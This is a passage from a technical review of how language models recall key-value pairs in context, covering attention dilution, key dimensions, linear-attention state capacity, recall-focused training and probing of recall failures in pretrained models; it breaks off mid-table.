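Stick-breaking attention, the softer attention that Brösamle hardened, provides the most direct evidence that small misplaced weights cause errors. Working backwards from the most recent token, each position takes a fraction of the remaining weight. One wrong key that takes 0.1% of it does little damage, but after 4,000 such keys, less than 2% is left for earlier tokens.

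Brösamle trained three of these models on 8 pairs without hardening them. They scored 6%, 98% and 94% on 512 pairs, and 0%, 23% and 9% on 4,096. Brösamle then set every fraction below 0.1 to zero at test time, without retraining, and all three models scored above 90% on 4,096 pairs. They had learned to find the right key, but the small fractions had used up the weight before it reached that key. Softmax divides its weight differently, so it may begin to fail at a different number of pairs.

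Models made errors at a much lower load when keys had several values. Brösamle paired each of 64 keys with four different values, in random order, and then queried each key once. None of the models had seen repeated keys in training. The softmax transformers gave an average probability of 53% to the latest value and about 21% to the three older ones together. The remaining 26% went to tokens that had never followed that key. Gated DeltaNet gave 23% to the latest value, and the exact-match models gave it 99.6%.

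### How many dimensions the keys need

A transformer can also fail because its queries and keys have too few dimensions to tell items apart. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies how many dimensions a layer needs when each of m items has one fixed partner. The model stores these partners in its weights during training. It then sees 16 items at a time and has to decide which of them are partners.

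A counting argument gives the minimum total key dimension K, which is the number of key dimensions in all heads together. Specifying a partner for each of m items takes on the order of m log m bits, and different assignments of partners need different weights. The query and key matrices contain 2dK weights, where d is the model width. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, K has to grow at least in proportion to (m log m)/d.

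Adler tested this by training models with 64 to 512 items and widths of 16 to 64, and finding the smallest K at which they scored at least 99%. The score was F1, which counts both missed partners and false ones. Performance changed abruptly near the limit, and the smallest sufficient K was close to

K ≈ 1.19 × m log m / d

Going from 256 to 512 items therefore takes about 2.25 times as many key dimensions. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* gives a limit of the same form for matrix memories, where the number of weights grows as n log n. In both cases the weights have to store a list of fixed pairings.

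How a model divides these dimensions among heads also matters. When there are more items than embedding dimensions, the embeddings overlap, and a head that handles all the items picks up interference from all of them. Several narrow heads can each handle a smaller group, with less interference. Adler confirmed this advantage in a full transformer layer, using 6,144 tokens and their embeddings from GPT-2, an early language model. Models with several heads approached perfect accuracy at K = 512. With one head and K of at least 256, some runs scored close to zero and the rest stayed around 81%.

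Adler's limit doesn't apply directly to associative recall, where the rule is much simpler because every query must be matched to an identical token. For 4,096 items and a width of 64, the formula gives a K of more than 600, but Brösamle's softmax models needed a K of only 64. Those models didn't have to store a separate partner for each key.

Adler also proves that, with softmax, each head's width must grow with the square of the logarithm of the input length. The proof uses the dilution formula and a construction that fixes the sizes of the query and key entries. A trained model can make those entries larger, which increases the margin without adding dimensions.

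### Shrinking the keys until similar ones collide

For associative recall, keys only need enough dimensions to be distinguishable. *Thin Keys, Full Values* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in small controlled tasks, selecting among N items by content took about log₂N dimensions, or about 12 for 4,096 keys. This makes sense if each dimension is either +1 or −1, because 12 such entries give 4,096 different codes.

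With so few dimensions, some wrong keys score closer to the right key than others. Each code has 12 neighbours that differ from it in one place. If every mismatch lowers the score by 4.7, the right key gets 90% of the weight and its 12 neighbours get nearly all of the rest. With 11 dimensions, two keys would have to share each code, and if both were in the input, the model could only guess between their values. Keys with intermediate coordinates could fit more items into the same space, but their scores would be closer together. When a model with narrow keys fails, it should therefore return the value of one particular similar key.

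Yao and colleagues also reduced the key dimensions of models already trained on text. In GPT-2, keeping 192 of 768 key dimensions raised perplexity by 26%. Reducing the queries instead raised it by 181%, and reducing both raised it by 265%. When they reduced only the keys and then briefly retrained the query and key matrices, perplexity was 1.8% higher than in a full-size model with the same extra training.

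Arora and colleagues found with gated convolutions that average perplexity can hide a large loss in recall, so these results don't show how many dimensions GPT-2 needs for retrieval. Running MQAR on the reduced models before retraining would test that directly, and could provide examples of recall failure in a model trained on text.

### Choosing a setting for collecting failures

A transformer makes very few errors when pairs are added, as long as the total stays within the range it was trained on. Other changes cause more errors, and each should lead to a different kind of wrong answer.

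| Change | What goes wrong | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs hundreds of times longer than in training | Many small weights drown out the right one | Almost any value, since the output blends many of them |
| Too few key dimensions | Similar keys get similar scores | The value of one particular other key |
| Several values for the same key | Older matches compete with the latest | Often an older value of that key |
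| Training without a curriculum or for too few steps | The model never learns to match keys | A value from the list, whatever the query |

The first two predictions follow from the mechanism, but experimenters still need to check them by classifying the errors that models make. The third agrees with Brösamle's test of repeated keys. The fourth agrees with the behavior of Çakar and Pehlevan's failed transformer, which gave the same answer to every query about a passage.

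Very long inputs are probably the best choice for studying failed retrieval. The softmax model of Vasylenko and colleagues was almost perfect at 1,024 tokens, which shows that it had learned the task, but it failed about one time in five at 16,384 tokens. A model that never learned to match keys can fail even more often, but its errors reveal little about how retrieval fails.

Brösamle's test-time change, which sets small attention weights to zero, can also help identify the cause of a particular failure. If the change restores the right answer, the cause was dilution. It would not fix an error in which a wrong key had the highest score.

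## Does the limit of one small layer hold in a language model?

In November 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether a limit measured in small, task-trained models also holds at the size used in language models. They counted how many pairs small linear-attention layers can recall, predicted the number for a layer with a state 32 times larger, and then trained layers of that size. The prediction was fairly close, but a language model with 20 such layers, trained on text in the usual way, could barely copy a passage that should have fit in a single layer.

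### The earlier explanation: too little memory

Two studies from 2024 had explained poor recall mainly by the size of the state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, asked models to read a string and then write it out again. A fixed-state model has to hold the whole string in its state before it starts writing. If the state has b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ different forms, and each form leads to one written string. There are Dᴸ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so

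share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A state that is more than one bit too small therefore fails on more than half of all strings, and each further missing bit halves the share it can get right. A transformer can avoid this limit by searching the original string for the last few tokens it has written and copying the token that follows them. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough for random strings, with a width that grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

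They then compared two families of pretrained models, Mamba and the transformer Pythia, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the Pile, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at the same size. The researchers gave each model a phone book of random names and numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia did better than the largest Mamba. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at copying ordinary text. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes the text harder to compress, even the largest Mamba failed on every string of 300 tokens.

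Small models trained from scratch gave more direct evidence that memory matters. On inputs longer than those in training, Mamba did badly when the query came after the text, but had no trouble when the query came first and it could discard everything in the text except the answer.

The proof doesn't explain the results for the pretrained models. Jelassi and colleagues calculated that even 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They noted that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts they failed to copy, and suggested that the transformer's design makes copying easier. In their own training runs, transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model needed.

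*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* measured the effect of state size more directly, by training six designs on MQAR with up to 64 pairs and testing them with up to 256. A larger state almost always improved a design's accuracy, but some designs were much more accurate than others with the same amount of memory. The paper calls this tradeoff between memory and recall "fundamental".

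It also introduced Based, which combines linear attention with softmax attention over a short window, often 64 tokens. In Based language models with about 360 million parameters, state size had a less consistent effect. Making the linear-attention state about 12 times larger lowered perplexity on AR hits from 2.18 to 2.00. Accuracy on FDA, a test of extracting facts from long documents, was 12.8% with the smallest state and 12.9% with the largest. With two sizes in between, it was 11.7% and 20.9%. A transformer of about the same size scored 58%. If lack of memory were the main problem, accuracy should have risen more steadily with state size.

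### One pair for every 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto began with MQAR and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. Their standard small model had four heads, each with a 16-by-16 matrix, so its state held 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 numbers. As they added pairs to the input, the number it recalled approached 32. States of 256 and 4,096 numbers followed the same pattern, so for a state of S numbers,

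pairs recalled ≈ S / 32

They then kept the state size fixed and changed almost everything else about plain linear attention. The models had widths of 32 to 512, 1 to 16 heads, and 270,000 to 4.4 million parameters. They also tried matrices up to four times as long in one direction as in the other. Most models stayed close to S/32. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some lopsided matrices with few heads. Otherwise, extra parameters made little difference unless they also enlarged the state.

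This rule gives the number of correct answers, not the load a model can handle at high accuracy. In the comparison of layouts, each model received one pair for every 16 numbers in its state, so it got only about half of the pairs right. Accuracy fell gradually as pairs were added, as expected if interference causes the errors. If all the noise comes from other pairs, Koren and colleagues' formula for Mamba gives a similar accuracy at one pair per 16 numbers, about 47%.

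With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each recalled pair took about 36 numbers instead of 32. The difference makes sense in terms of information. In the smaller vocabulary, a value is one of 4,096 tokens, which takes 12 bits to specify. In the larger one, it is one of 16,384, which takes 14 bits:

12 bits / 32 numbers = 0.375 bits per number

14 bits / 36 numbers = 0.389 bits per number

The layers therefore stored slightly fewer pairs from the larger vocabulary but about the same amount of information. If each number in the state takes 16 bits, the recalled values account for about 2.4% of the raw storage. As in Koren and colleagues' Mamba models, interference limits recall long before the raw storage is full.

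Two other studies from 2026 support the link between state size and recall. *Triadic Linear Attention* enlarges the state by storing each value under two keys. Interference between two stored pairs then depends on the overlap between their first keys multiplied by the overlap between their second keys. If both overlaps are 0.25, only 0.0625 of the wrong value comes through. The second key also multiplies the size of the state by its own length, and the number of pairs the model could store grew roughly in proportion.

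*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* measured how large a state a gated linear-attention model needs to reach 90% accuracy. The median state dimension over five seeds was 8 for 8 pairs, 32 for 16 pairs and 64 for 24 pairs. Tripling the number of pairs from 8 to 24 required eight times the state, a steeper increase than in Lindqvist and Orvieto's rule. But the results varied widely between seeds, from 16 to 64 for 16 pairs and from 32 to 128 for 24 pairs. A run can also miss 90% because training went badly, so these results confirm that more pairs need a larger state but don't show how much larger.

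### The prediction for a full-size layer

Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models have 340 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each of their 20 layers has eight heads, each with a 128-by-128 matrix, which makes 131,072 numbers per layer. Dividing that by 36 gives a prediction of about 3,600 pairs for one layer.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained single layers of this size on MQAR and gradually increased the number of pairs. With 4,096 pairs in an input of about 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet recalled 3,442 (84.0%) and plain linear attention 3,018 (73.7%). These results are about 5% and 17% below the prediction, which is good agreement for a rule based on much smaller states.

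The test shows that one layer of ordinary size can learn to recall thousands of pairs, but it doesn't show exactly where the limit is. It ended at 4,096 pairs, or one for every 32 numbers in the state, while the comparison of small layouts had used one for every 16. At that load, which would be 8,192 pairs here, the layers might have recalled somewhat more.

### Copying random tokens

The researchers also trained single layers to copy. This task provides no separate keys, so a layer has to make its own, presumably from the tokens just before the one it needs. They scored the copy with teacher forcing, supplying the correct preceding tokens at every step, even after the model made a mistake. They froze the memory during copying so the layer couldn't overwrite the original.

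With 4,096 possible tokens, small layers copied about S/30 tokens correctly, almost the same as their limit on MQAR. Full-size layers then received 4,096 random tokens from the vocabulary of 32,000. Plain linear attention copied 3,743 correctly and DeltaNet copied 3,701. Measured in bits, the two tasks give similar results over a wide range of state sizes:

| Test | Numbers in the state per item recalled | Bits per item | Bits per number |
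|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, small layers, 8,192 tokens | 32 | 12 | 0.38 |
| MQAR, small layers, 32,768 tokens | 36 | 14 | 0.39 |
| Copying, small layers | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| MQAR, full-size DeltaNet | 38 | 14 | 0.37 |
| Copying, full-size DeltaNet | 35 | 15 | 0.42 |

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) used its memory less well. It combines the delta rule with fading and learns a separate fading rate for each key dimension. At full size, it copied only 48.5% of the random tokens. In this model, 44% of the key dimensions lost half their contents in less than one token, leaving about 72 of the 128 in each head useful. Gated DeltaNet, which has one fading rate per head, scored 88.0%. It had learned to fade so slowly that its memory would take more than a billion tokens to lose half its contents.

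KDA's state was just as large, so its low score came from failing to learn to retain information for long. Turning off the fading afterwards reduced KDA's accuracy to 0.4%, because the rest of the layer had adapted to it.

### The same memory after ordinary training

The single layers had trained only on recall. To see what ordinary language training produces, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained the 340-million-parameter models on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They then gave DeltaNet and a softmax transformer the same passage twice in a row and measured how well each predicted the second copy.

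Some words in a passage are easy to guess without having seen it before, especially with teacher forcing, so the researchers also tested the models with the first copy removed. DeltaNet still predicted about half of the tokens correctly. With the first copy present, it predicted 56% of the tokens in a 2,048-token passage, so having already read the passage hardly helped. The softmax transformer predicted 95.4%.

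At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet gained almost nothing from the first copy. The transformer also failed, scoring 33%, but the two copies together were now twice as long as any sequence it was trained on.

The researchers then trained both models further on copying passages of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy rose to 99.8% and the transformer's to 100%. The extra training changed only how DeltaNet used its state, not the state's size, so lack of memory can't have caused its earlier failure.

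DeltaNet also did better on passages longer than those in its copy training. The transformer's score fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384. After more training on long passages, DeltaNet reached 98% at 16,384 tokens and 77% at 32,768, or about 25,000 correct tokens. If the items could be divided perfectly among all 20 layers, DeltaNet could store about 73,000 random items under the rule of one item per 36 numbers, so this result is well within the estimated limit.

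The extra training reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.4% to 22.4% when the first copy was absent. The experiment therefore shows that the memory can hold a long passage, but not that one model can both copy this well and remain good at predicting new text.

### Why ordinary training develops so little recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto think that ordinary text does too little to train recall in these models. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their test sample were AR hits, and most of those repeated something from the last 511 tokens. DeltaNet's loss was 0.46 higher than the transformer's on the few AR hits that reached back further, but only 0.04 higher on tokens that weren't AR hits.

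The distant AR hits made up 0.29% of all tokens, so closing DeltaNet's entire gap of 0.46 on them would lower its average loss by about 0.0013 (0.0029 × 0.46), out of roughly 2.4. Training minimises this average, and almost any small improvement in predicting common words would lower it more.

The gap was largest when a model had to match an exact cue. The comparison covered second mentions of rare tokens, at least 512 tokens after the first. The four fixed-state designs had 0.52 to 0.85 more loss than softmax attention when the same token came before both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 more when a different token came before the second.

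Ordinary questions can hide this weakness. In one test, the researchers replaced the answers in documents from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with random words, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". The models could then give the new answer only by using the document. When the prompt ended with the original question, the model with softmax attention gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the model with KDA 14.4%. When the prompt instead ended with the four words that came before the answer in the document, the scores were 73.8% and 60.3%. The two models had seemed nearly equal on the original questions because both often failed to use the document.

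A lack of recall in the training text can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax transformer learned to copy from the same text. Recall also seems harder to learn with linear attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto cite earlier work showing that linear attention is spread more evenly across tokens and favours recent ones. A small training benefit from recall may therefore be enough for softmax attention to learn it, but not for linear attention.

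The fading rates in *Triadic Linear Attention* fit this explanation. In its ordinary Gated DeltaNet language models, the median head took 5.1 tokens to lose half its contents, while Lindqvist and Orvieto's copy-trained Gated DeltaNet layer took more than a billion. The models differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that language training led most heads to track the last few words. Fading can't be the only problem, though, because plain DeltaNet doesn't fade and still failed to copy.

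### Making recall count for more in training

If the incentive is too weak, strengthening it should improve recall without a larger state. Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two ways of strengthening it during the last 20% of training, keeping the number of training tokens the same.

The first was sentence repetition, which meant copying stretches of text averaging 64 tokens to a later point in the same input until about 10% of the tokens were copies. This raised the share of AR hits from 1.7% to 2.86%.

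The other change gave more weight to tokens that the model could predict better with a long context. For each token, they compared the probability the model gave it with the full context and with at most 512 tokens of context. If the full context made the token at least e (about 2.7) times as likely, its weight in the loss was

weight = min(probability with full context / probability with short context, 5)

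Otherwise the weight was 1. For example, a token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.3 got a weight of 3, one that rose from 0.1 to 0.8 got the maximum of 5, and one that rose from 0.1 to 0.2 stayed at 1. The rule also skipped tokens whose short context had fewer than 128 tokens. One weakness of this method is that it gives no extra weight to tokens that depend on a skill the model lacks completely. If the model hasn't yet learned to use a distant clue, the longer context doesn't raise the token's probability.

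The table shows the results for KDA, the best of the four fixed-state designs at recall. Extraction is the average accuracy on two tests of finding facts in documents, and question answering is the average on four sets of questions with supporting documents. Perplexity is the average on two collections of ordinary text.

| Model and training | Extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
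| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax attention, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax attention, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Averaged over the four fixed-state designs, the two changes together raised extraction by 18.5 percentage points and question answering by 5.2, and increased perplexity by 2.0. Using them throughout training improved KDA's extraction by another 10 points, with about the same increase in perplexity. In a smaller model with 62 million parameters, sentence repetition also helped more when it covered all of training, improving recall by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 points when it covered only the last 10%.

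Raising the share of copied text from 10% to 22% improved KDA's extraction by only one more point and nearly doubled the increase in loss on ordinary text. At 58%, extraction was worse than at 22%. Giving every AR hit five times the usual weight, with no other change, raised extraction by only 2.6 points, much less than the context-based weights did, perhaps because AR hits cover only exact repetition.

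The two changes also closed the gap on distant AR hits with a softmax transformer that had standard training, but softmax attention improved too when it was trained the same way. With the changes applied to both models, DeltaNet's extra loss on distant AR hits was 0.32, down from 0.46 when both had standard training. The gap shrank by roughly 30% to 40% for all four designs. Better training made fixed-state models much better at recall, but most of softmax attention's advantage remained.

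The improvement was also uneven in needle-in-a-haystack tests. KDA trained with both changes throughout averaged 54.4%, compared with 37.2% after standard training. But in a version that hides a number in natural text, it scored 99% with about 2,000 tokens, 40% with 4,000 and 97% with 8,000. A memory that was too small for 4,000 tokens should also fail at 8,000, so something else caused the drop. The model may have retained the number but failed to produce it for that prompt. With a slightly different prompt and teacher forcing, it predicted 95% of the answer tokens correctly at 4,000.

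*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) had already improved recall by continuing to train Mamba models and hybrids of Mamba and attention on text that included paraphrases of its own contents. The method worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and didn't reduce their scores on commonsense reasoning. Paraphrases may also teach a model to find information that reappears in different words, which exact copies can't do.

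### What a larger state adds

*Triadic Linear Attention* found that enlarging a language model's memory improves recall even with ordinary training, although ordinary models use little of the memory they have. Making the state of Gated DeltaNet eight times larger added only 1.2% to the parameter count. At about 400 million parameters, average accuracy on six recall tests rose from 26.2% to 33.1%, while a transformer scored 41.6%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the average rose from 36.1% to 44.4%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell at both sizes, so recall improved without making language modelling worse. Training was about 30% slower, though.

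Lindqvist and Orvieto's two training changes raised KDA's average on the same six tests from 27.1% to 36.4% without increasing its state size. Training and memory both matter, but the two studies used different models and training data, so we can't conclude that training matters more.

A larger state could help even when the old one wasn't full, because it lets a model keep different parts of its memory for different lengths of time. The enlarged models divided each head's memory into eight slices, each with its own fading rate. The shortest-lived slice typically lost half its contents in 0.2 tokens, and the longest-lived in 1,080. The original model had one fading rate per head, so it couldn't keep distant facts in a head that also had to clear recent words quickly. Neither study combined a larger state with training for recall, which would show whether the gains from the two add together.

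## How many assignments pretrained transformers can recall

Brösamle's two-layer softmax transformers recalled 4,096 pairs, but they were trained only on recall. Many transformers trained on text start to confuse pairs in lists of fewer than ten. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured this zero-shot in more than 30 publicly released models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Each trial lists K nouns, each paired with one of 25 possible actions in a form like "lamp: repair". Filler text follows, and then a query such as "The task for lamp is:". The model's answer is the action it scores highest, so random guessing is right 4% of the time.

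This task is harder in one respect than MQAR, where a model can copy whatever followed the key earlier. Here a colon follows "lamp" in the list, and the model has to look past it to find the action. That may be one reason these limits are so much lower than the 256 pairs at which Llama 2's perplexity was still flat in Arora and colleagues' test.

### Two measures of the same midpoint

The researchers use two measures, both based on the midpoint between chance and a model's accuracy with one pair. For a model that scores 96% with one pair, the midpoint is 50%. K50 is the load at which a smooth curve fitted to the model's accuracy at many loads crosses the midpoint. The coarser measure, k*, is the smallest load tested at which accuracy is below the midpoint.

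A model gets about half its answers wrong at its K50, so K50 is not a load it handles well. The accuracy at the midpoint also varies between models. Eleven of the 12 models with full curves scored at least 92% with one pair, but Pythia-160M scored only 59%, so its midpoint is about 31%.

K50 doesn't settle which model is better at high accuracy, either. The fitted curve is

share of above-chance accuracy that remains = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^β)

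where β sets how steeply accuracy falls, and ranged from 0.5 to 1.8. Suppose one model has a K50 of 20 and a β of 0.8, and another has a K50 of 10 and a β of 1.5. By this formula, the first keeps 90% of its above-chance accuracy up to a load of only 1.3, and the second up to 2.3. The model with half the K50 is the better choice for anyone who needs reliable answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha derived this possibility from the formula and didn't observe such a reversal. But the models with a higher K50 did tend to have a flatter curve, so it could well happen.

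### Model size and training recipe

The researchers fitted K50 against size in 11 models with 125 million to 2.8 billion parameters:

K50 ∝ (number of parameters)^0.82

Doubling a model's size therefore multiplies K50 by about 1.8. The exponent is uncertain, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.25. The fit has an R² of 0.73, so size accounts for 73% of the variation in K50 on a logarithmic scale. The curve gives about 2 pairs at 125 million parameters and 11 at 1 billion, but individual models can be far from it. OPT-1.3B, a 2022 model from Meta, had a K50 of 38, compared with about 13 on the curve. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the law only after looking at the data, and they say it still needs a test planned in advance.

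A broader sweep of 30 models from ten families used k*. It left out the smallest Pythia model, which scored 7% with a single pair.

| Models | Parameters | k* |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| OPT | 1.3B, 6.7B | 10, at least 24 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |
| OLMo-2, at four stages of training | 7B | 16 at every stage |
| OLMoE | 7B | 6 |

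Pythia's recall hardly improved over a 29-fold range of model sizes. The median k* was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023, such as Pythia and OPT, and 16 for newer ones. "Recipe" here covers everything that changed between the generations, including data, architecture and tokenizer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that every Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, while Qwen3, the generation after Qwen2.5, trained on 36 trillion. If the amount of training limits recall, enlarging Pythia without giving it more text might not improve it.

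A k* of 3 is very low. A model that ignored the nouns and picked a listed action at random would be right every time with one pair, half the time with two and a third of the time with three, for a K50 of about 1.9. The weakest models still linked some actions to nouns. With 8 pairs and no filler, four models with a k* below 8 scored 27% to 38%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the listed actions.

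On the finer curves, the difference between recipes disappeared once the researchers adjusted for model size. But that analysis had little chance of detecting a difference, because it included only three newer models, none larger than 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers left out a fourth, OLMo-2-1B, because it was still above its midpoint at 64 pairs, the longest list tested, and so had no measurable K50. Since 64 pairs is already about six times the K50 that the curve predicts for a model of that size, the fit omits the model that would have most strongly supported a recipe effect.

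The broader sweep has the opposite weakness, because its models differ in both training recipe and size. Nine of the 12 newer models have about 7 billion parameters, but only three of the 17 older ones have more than 3 billion. Size can't explain everything, since Pythia stayed at 4 assignments even with 12 billion parameters, while OLMo-2 reached 16 with 7 billion. The recipe's date can't explain everything either, since the older OPT-6.7B did better than most of the newer models.

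The two measures also give different results for individual models. OPT-1.3B has a k* of 10 and a K50 of 38, although both should mark the same midpoint. One possible reason is that k* depends on the first score below the midpoint, so a single unlucky score can set it, while K50 uses the whole curve. Because k* is a coarse measure, models with the same k* can also perform differently. OLMo-2 had the same k* before and after instruction training, but *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports that the instruction-trained model scored 94% and the original 69% in a test with 8 pairs and 64 filler tokens.

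The training recipe probably matters for models above 3 billion parameters, but full curves for models of that size would be much better evidence than k*.

### The factor of 26

The largest transformers that Ravulapalli and Chadha trained directly on the task had 5 million parameters and could learn about 3.7 pairs. The fitted law gives 0.14 pairs for a model of that size. The ratio is 26, but this doesn't necessarily mean that direct training increases capacity 26-fold.

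The researchers reject that conclusion, with good reason. The 3.7 comes from the share of 400 training runs that learned the task at each load, so it describes how often training succeeds, whereas K50 describes how the accuracy of one finished model falls. The law is also being applied far outside its range, because the smallest model used to fit it was 25 times larger.

A K50 of 0.14 is impossible, because K50 is the load at the midpoint of the decline from accuracy with one pair, which is always above 1. The fitted curve reaches 1 at roughly 55 million parameters and has no meaning below that size. Replacing 0.14 with the lower bound of 1 would reduce the ratio from 26 to 3.7, but the two numbers in the ratio would still measure different things.

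### How the baseline changes the effect of filler

Adding 256 filler tokens between the list and the query lowered accuracy even when the list had only one pair. Across 12 models, the median loss was about 14% of one-pair accuracy, and losses ranged from 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 54% for Pythia-410M.

The effect of filler on capacity depends on which one-pair accuracy defines the midpoint. Suppose a model with one pair scores 94% without filler and 76% with it, and in both cases keeps 62.5% of its above-chance accuracy at 6 pairs and 50% at 10.

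| Baseline for the run with filler | Midpoint | Load at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One-pair accuracy with filler (76%) | 40% | 10 pairs |
| One-pair accuracy without filler (94%) | 49% | 6 pairs |

Without filler, the midpoint is also at 10 pairs, so filler leaves capacity unchanged under the first baseline and cuts it by 40% under the second. The second baseline counts any damage that filler does to a single pair as lost capacity, even if extra pairs are no harder to handle than before, while the first excludes that damage. In the real models, the median share of capacity that remained was 96% under the first baseline and 54% under the second.

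Filler may make every answer less reliable, whatever the number of pairs, and another of the researchers' experiments suggests that in some models it also makes longer lists especially hard to recall. They gave eight models 8 pairs and increased the filler from nothing to 256 tokens. Median accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, and every model ended between 10% and 31%. If filler had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as it typically did with one pair, 14%, the median would have fallen only to about 47%. Even the largest one-pair loss, 54%, would have left about 26%. This is only a rough check, because the eight models aren't the same as the 12 above.

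The models with the highest initial scores were no less affected by filler. Some larger models are less affected, at least by other kinds of filler. In *Legible Failures*, Qwen2.5-14B scored 98% with 8 pairs and 64 random tokens. It scored 89% with 6 pairs and 256 tokens that resembled code, though in that test it only had to choose among the six listed actions.

### Lost storage and failed access

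When a model names the wrong action, it may never have tied the right one to its noun, or it may have done so and failed to use it. Suppose the model retains a pair with probability s, finds it at the query with probability a, and otherwise guesses among the 25 actions. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = 0.04 + 0.96 × s × a

An accuracy of 52% means that s × a is 0.5. The model could retain half the pairs and always find them, retain all of them and find half, or retain about 71% and find about 71% of those. Measuring accuracy at other loads doesn't distinguish these cases, because s and a may both change with the load. Any recall curve could therefore result from a failure of storage alone or a failure of access alone.

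Separating them requires looking inside the model. Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to read the right action from a model's internal numbers at the end of the query. Across 14 models, the probe was right about 32% of the time when the model answered wrongly, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting which actions were in the list, they kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer changed with the noun and was correct in about half of all cases.

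Pushing the model's internal state away from the answer it gave and towards the one the probe read raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models. Pythia-1.4B's accuracy rose from 32% to 75%. Random pushes of the same size fixed far fewer errors. The intervention did little for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where even a push towards the correct answer fixed only 18% of errors.

So in a fair number of failures, the model produced the wrong action even though the right one was already represented at the end of the query. The other failures are harder to classify, because the model may not have had the answer or may have represented it in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

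The N-back task, another memory test, provides similar evidence. A model reads a series of letters and decides whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) reports results for 15 pretrained models. When a model missed a match, its most important attention heads still attended to the right letter in 84% to 93% of cases. Sharpening those heads' attention barely helped, but partly erasing the identity of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 comparisons. In most of these misses, other letters seem to have interfered after the model found the right one. Dilution, which causes much of softmax attention's decline on very long inputs, is therefore an unlikely explanation.

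By contrast, when a model gave a false alarm, wrongly reporting a match because the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late, its attention was usually on that misplaced letter. Even then, a probe could generally detect from the model's internal state that the letter was in the wrong place.

In *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do working-memory tasks perfectly, but much larger pretrained models still made errors on them. The transformer design itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause of those errors.

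### Which trials fail

If pairs interfere because their nouns have similar internal representations, a query should fail more often when its noun resembles others in the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this on individual trials in seven models. They predicted failures first from a pair's place in the list alone, then from both its place and the overlap between the vectors at the noun positions.

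They scored the predictions by how often a randomly chosen failure got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 50%. Predictions based on place alone scored between 59% and 84%, and early pairs were the least likely to fail. Adding overlap changed the score by less than half a percentage point in every model.

Overlap also failed to predict which wrong answer a model gave. The action belonging to the most similar noun came up in 12% to 19% of failures, compared with 20% expected by chance. The transformers with too few key dimensions, described earlier, should instead return the value of one particular similar key. Pretrained models probably have more dimensions than they need. In eight models, the typical cosine between two nouns was only about 0.08 to 0.09 after the researchers removed the part of each vector that reflects its place in the list.

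The action comes after the noun, though, so a probe of the vectors at the noun positions read the noun perfectly but the action only at about chance. A later position can still use the noun's vector as an address to label the action. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) reports evidence of such labels, which connect a noun to its attribute and often still work when an experimenter transfers them to another kind of task. Overlap between the labels could cause errors that overlap between the nouns doesn't reveal.

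### Three ways to find a pair

A model can find a pair by its place in the list as well as by its key. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three mechanisms by copying a model's internal state from one prompt into another. In their example, the first prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers take the state at the end of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert it at the same point in the first. The new answer depends on what the state contained:

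| Mechanism | What the copied state contains | Answer in the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
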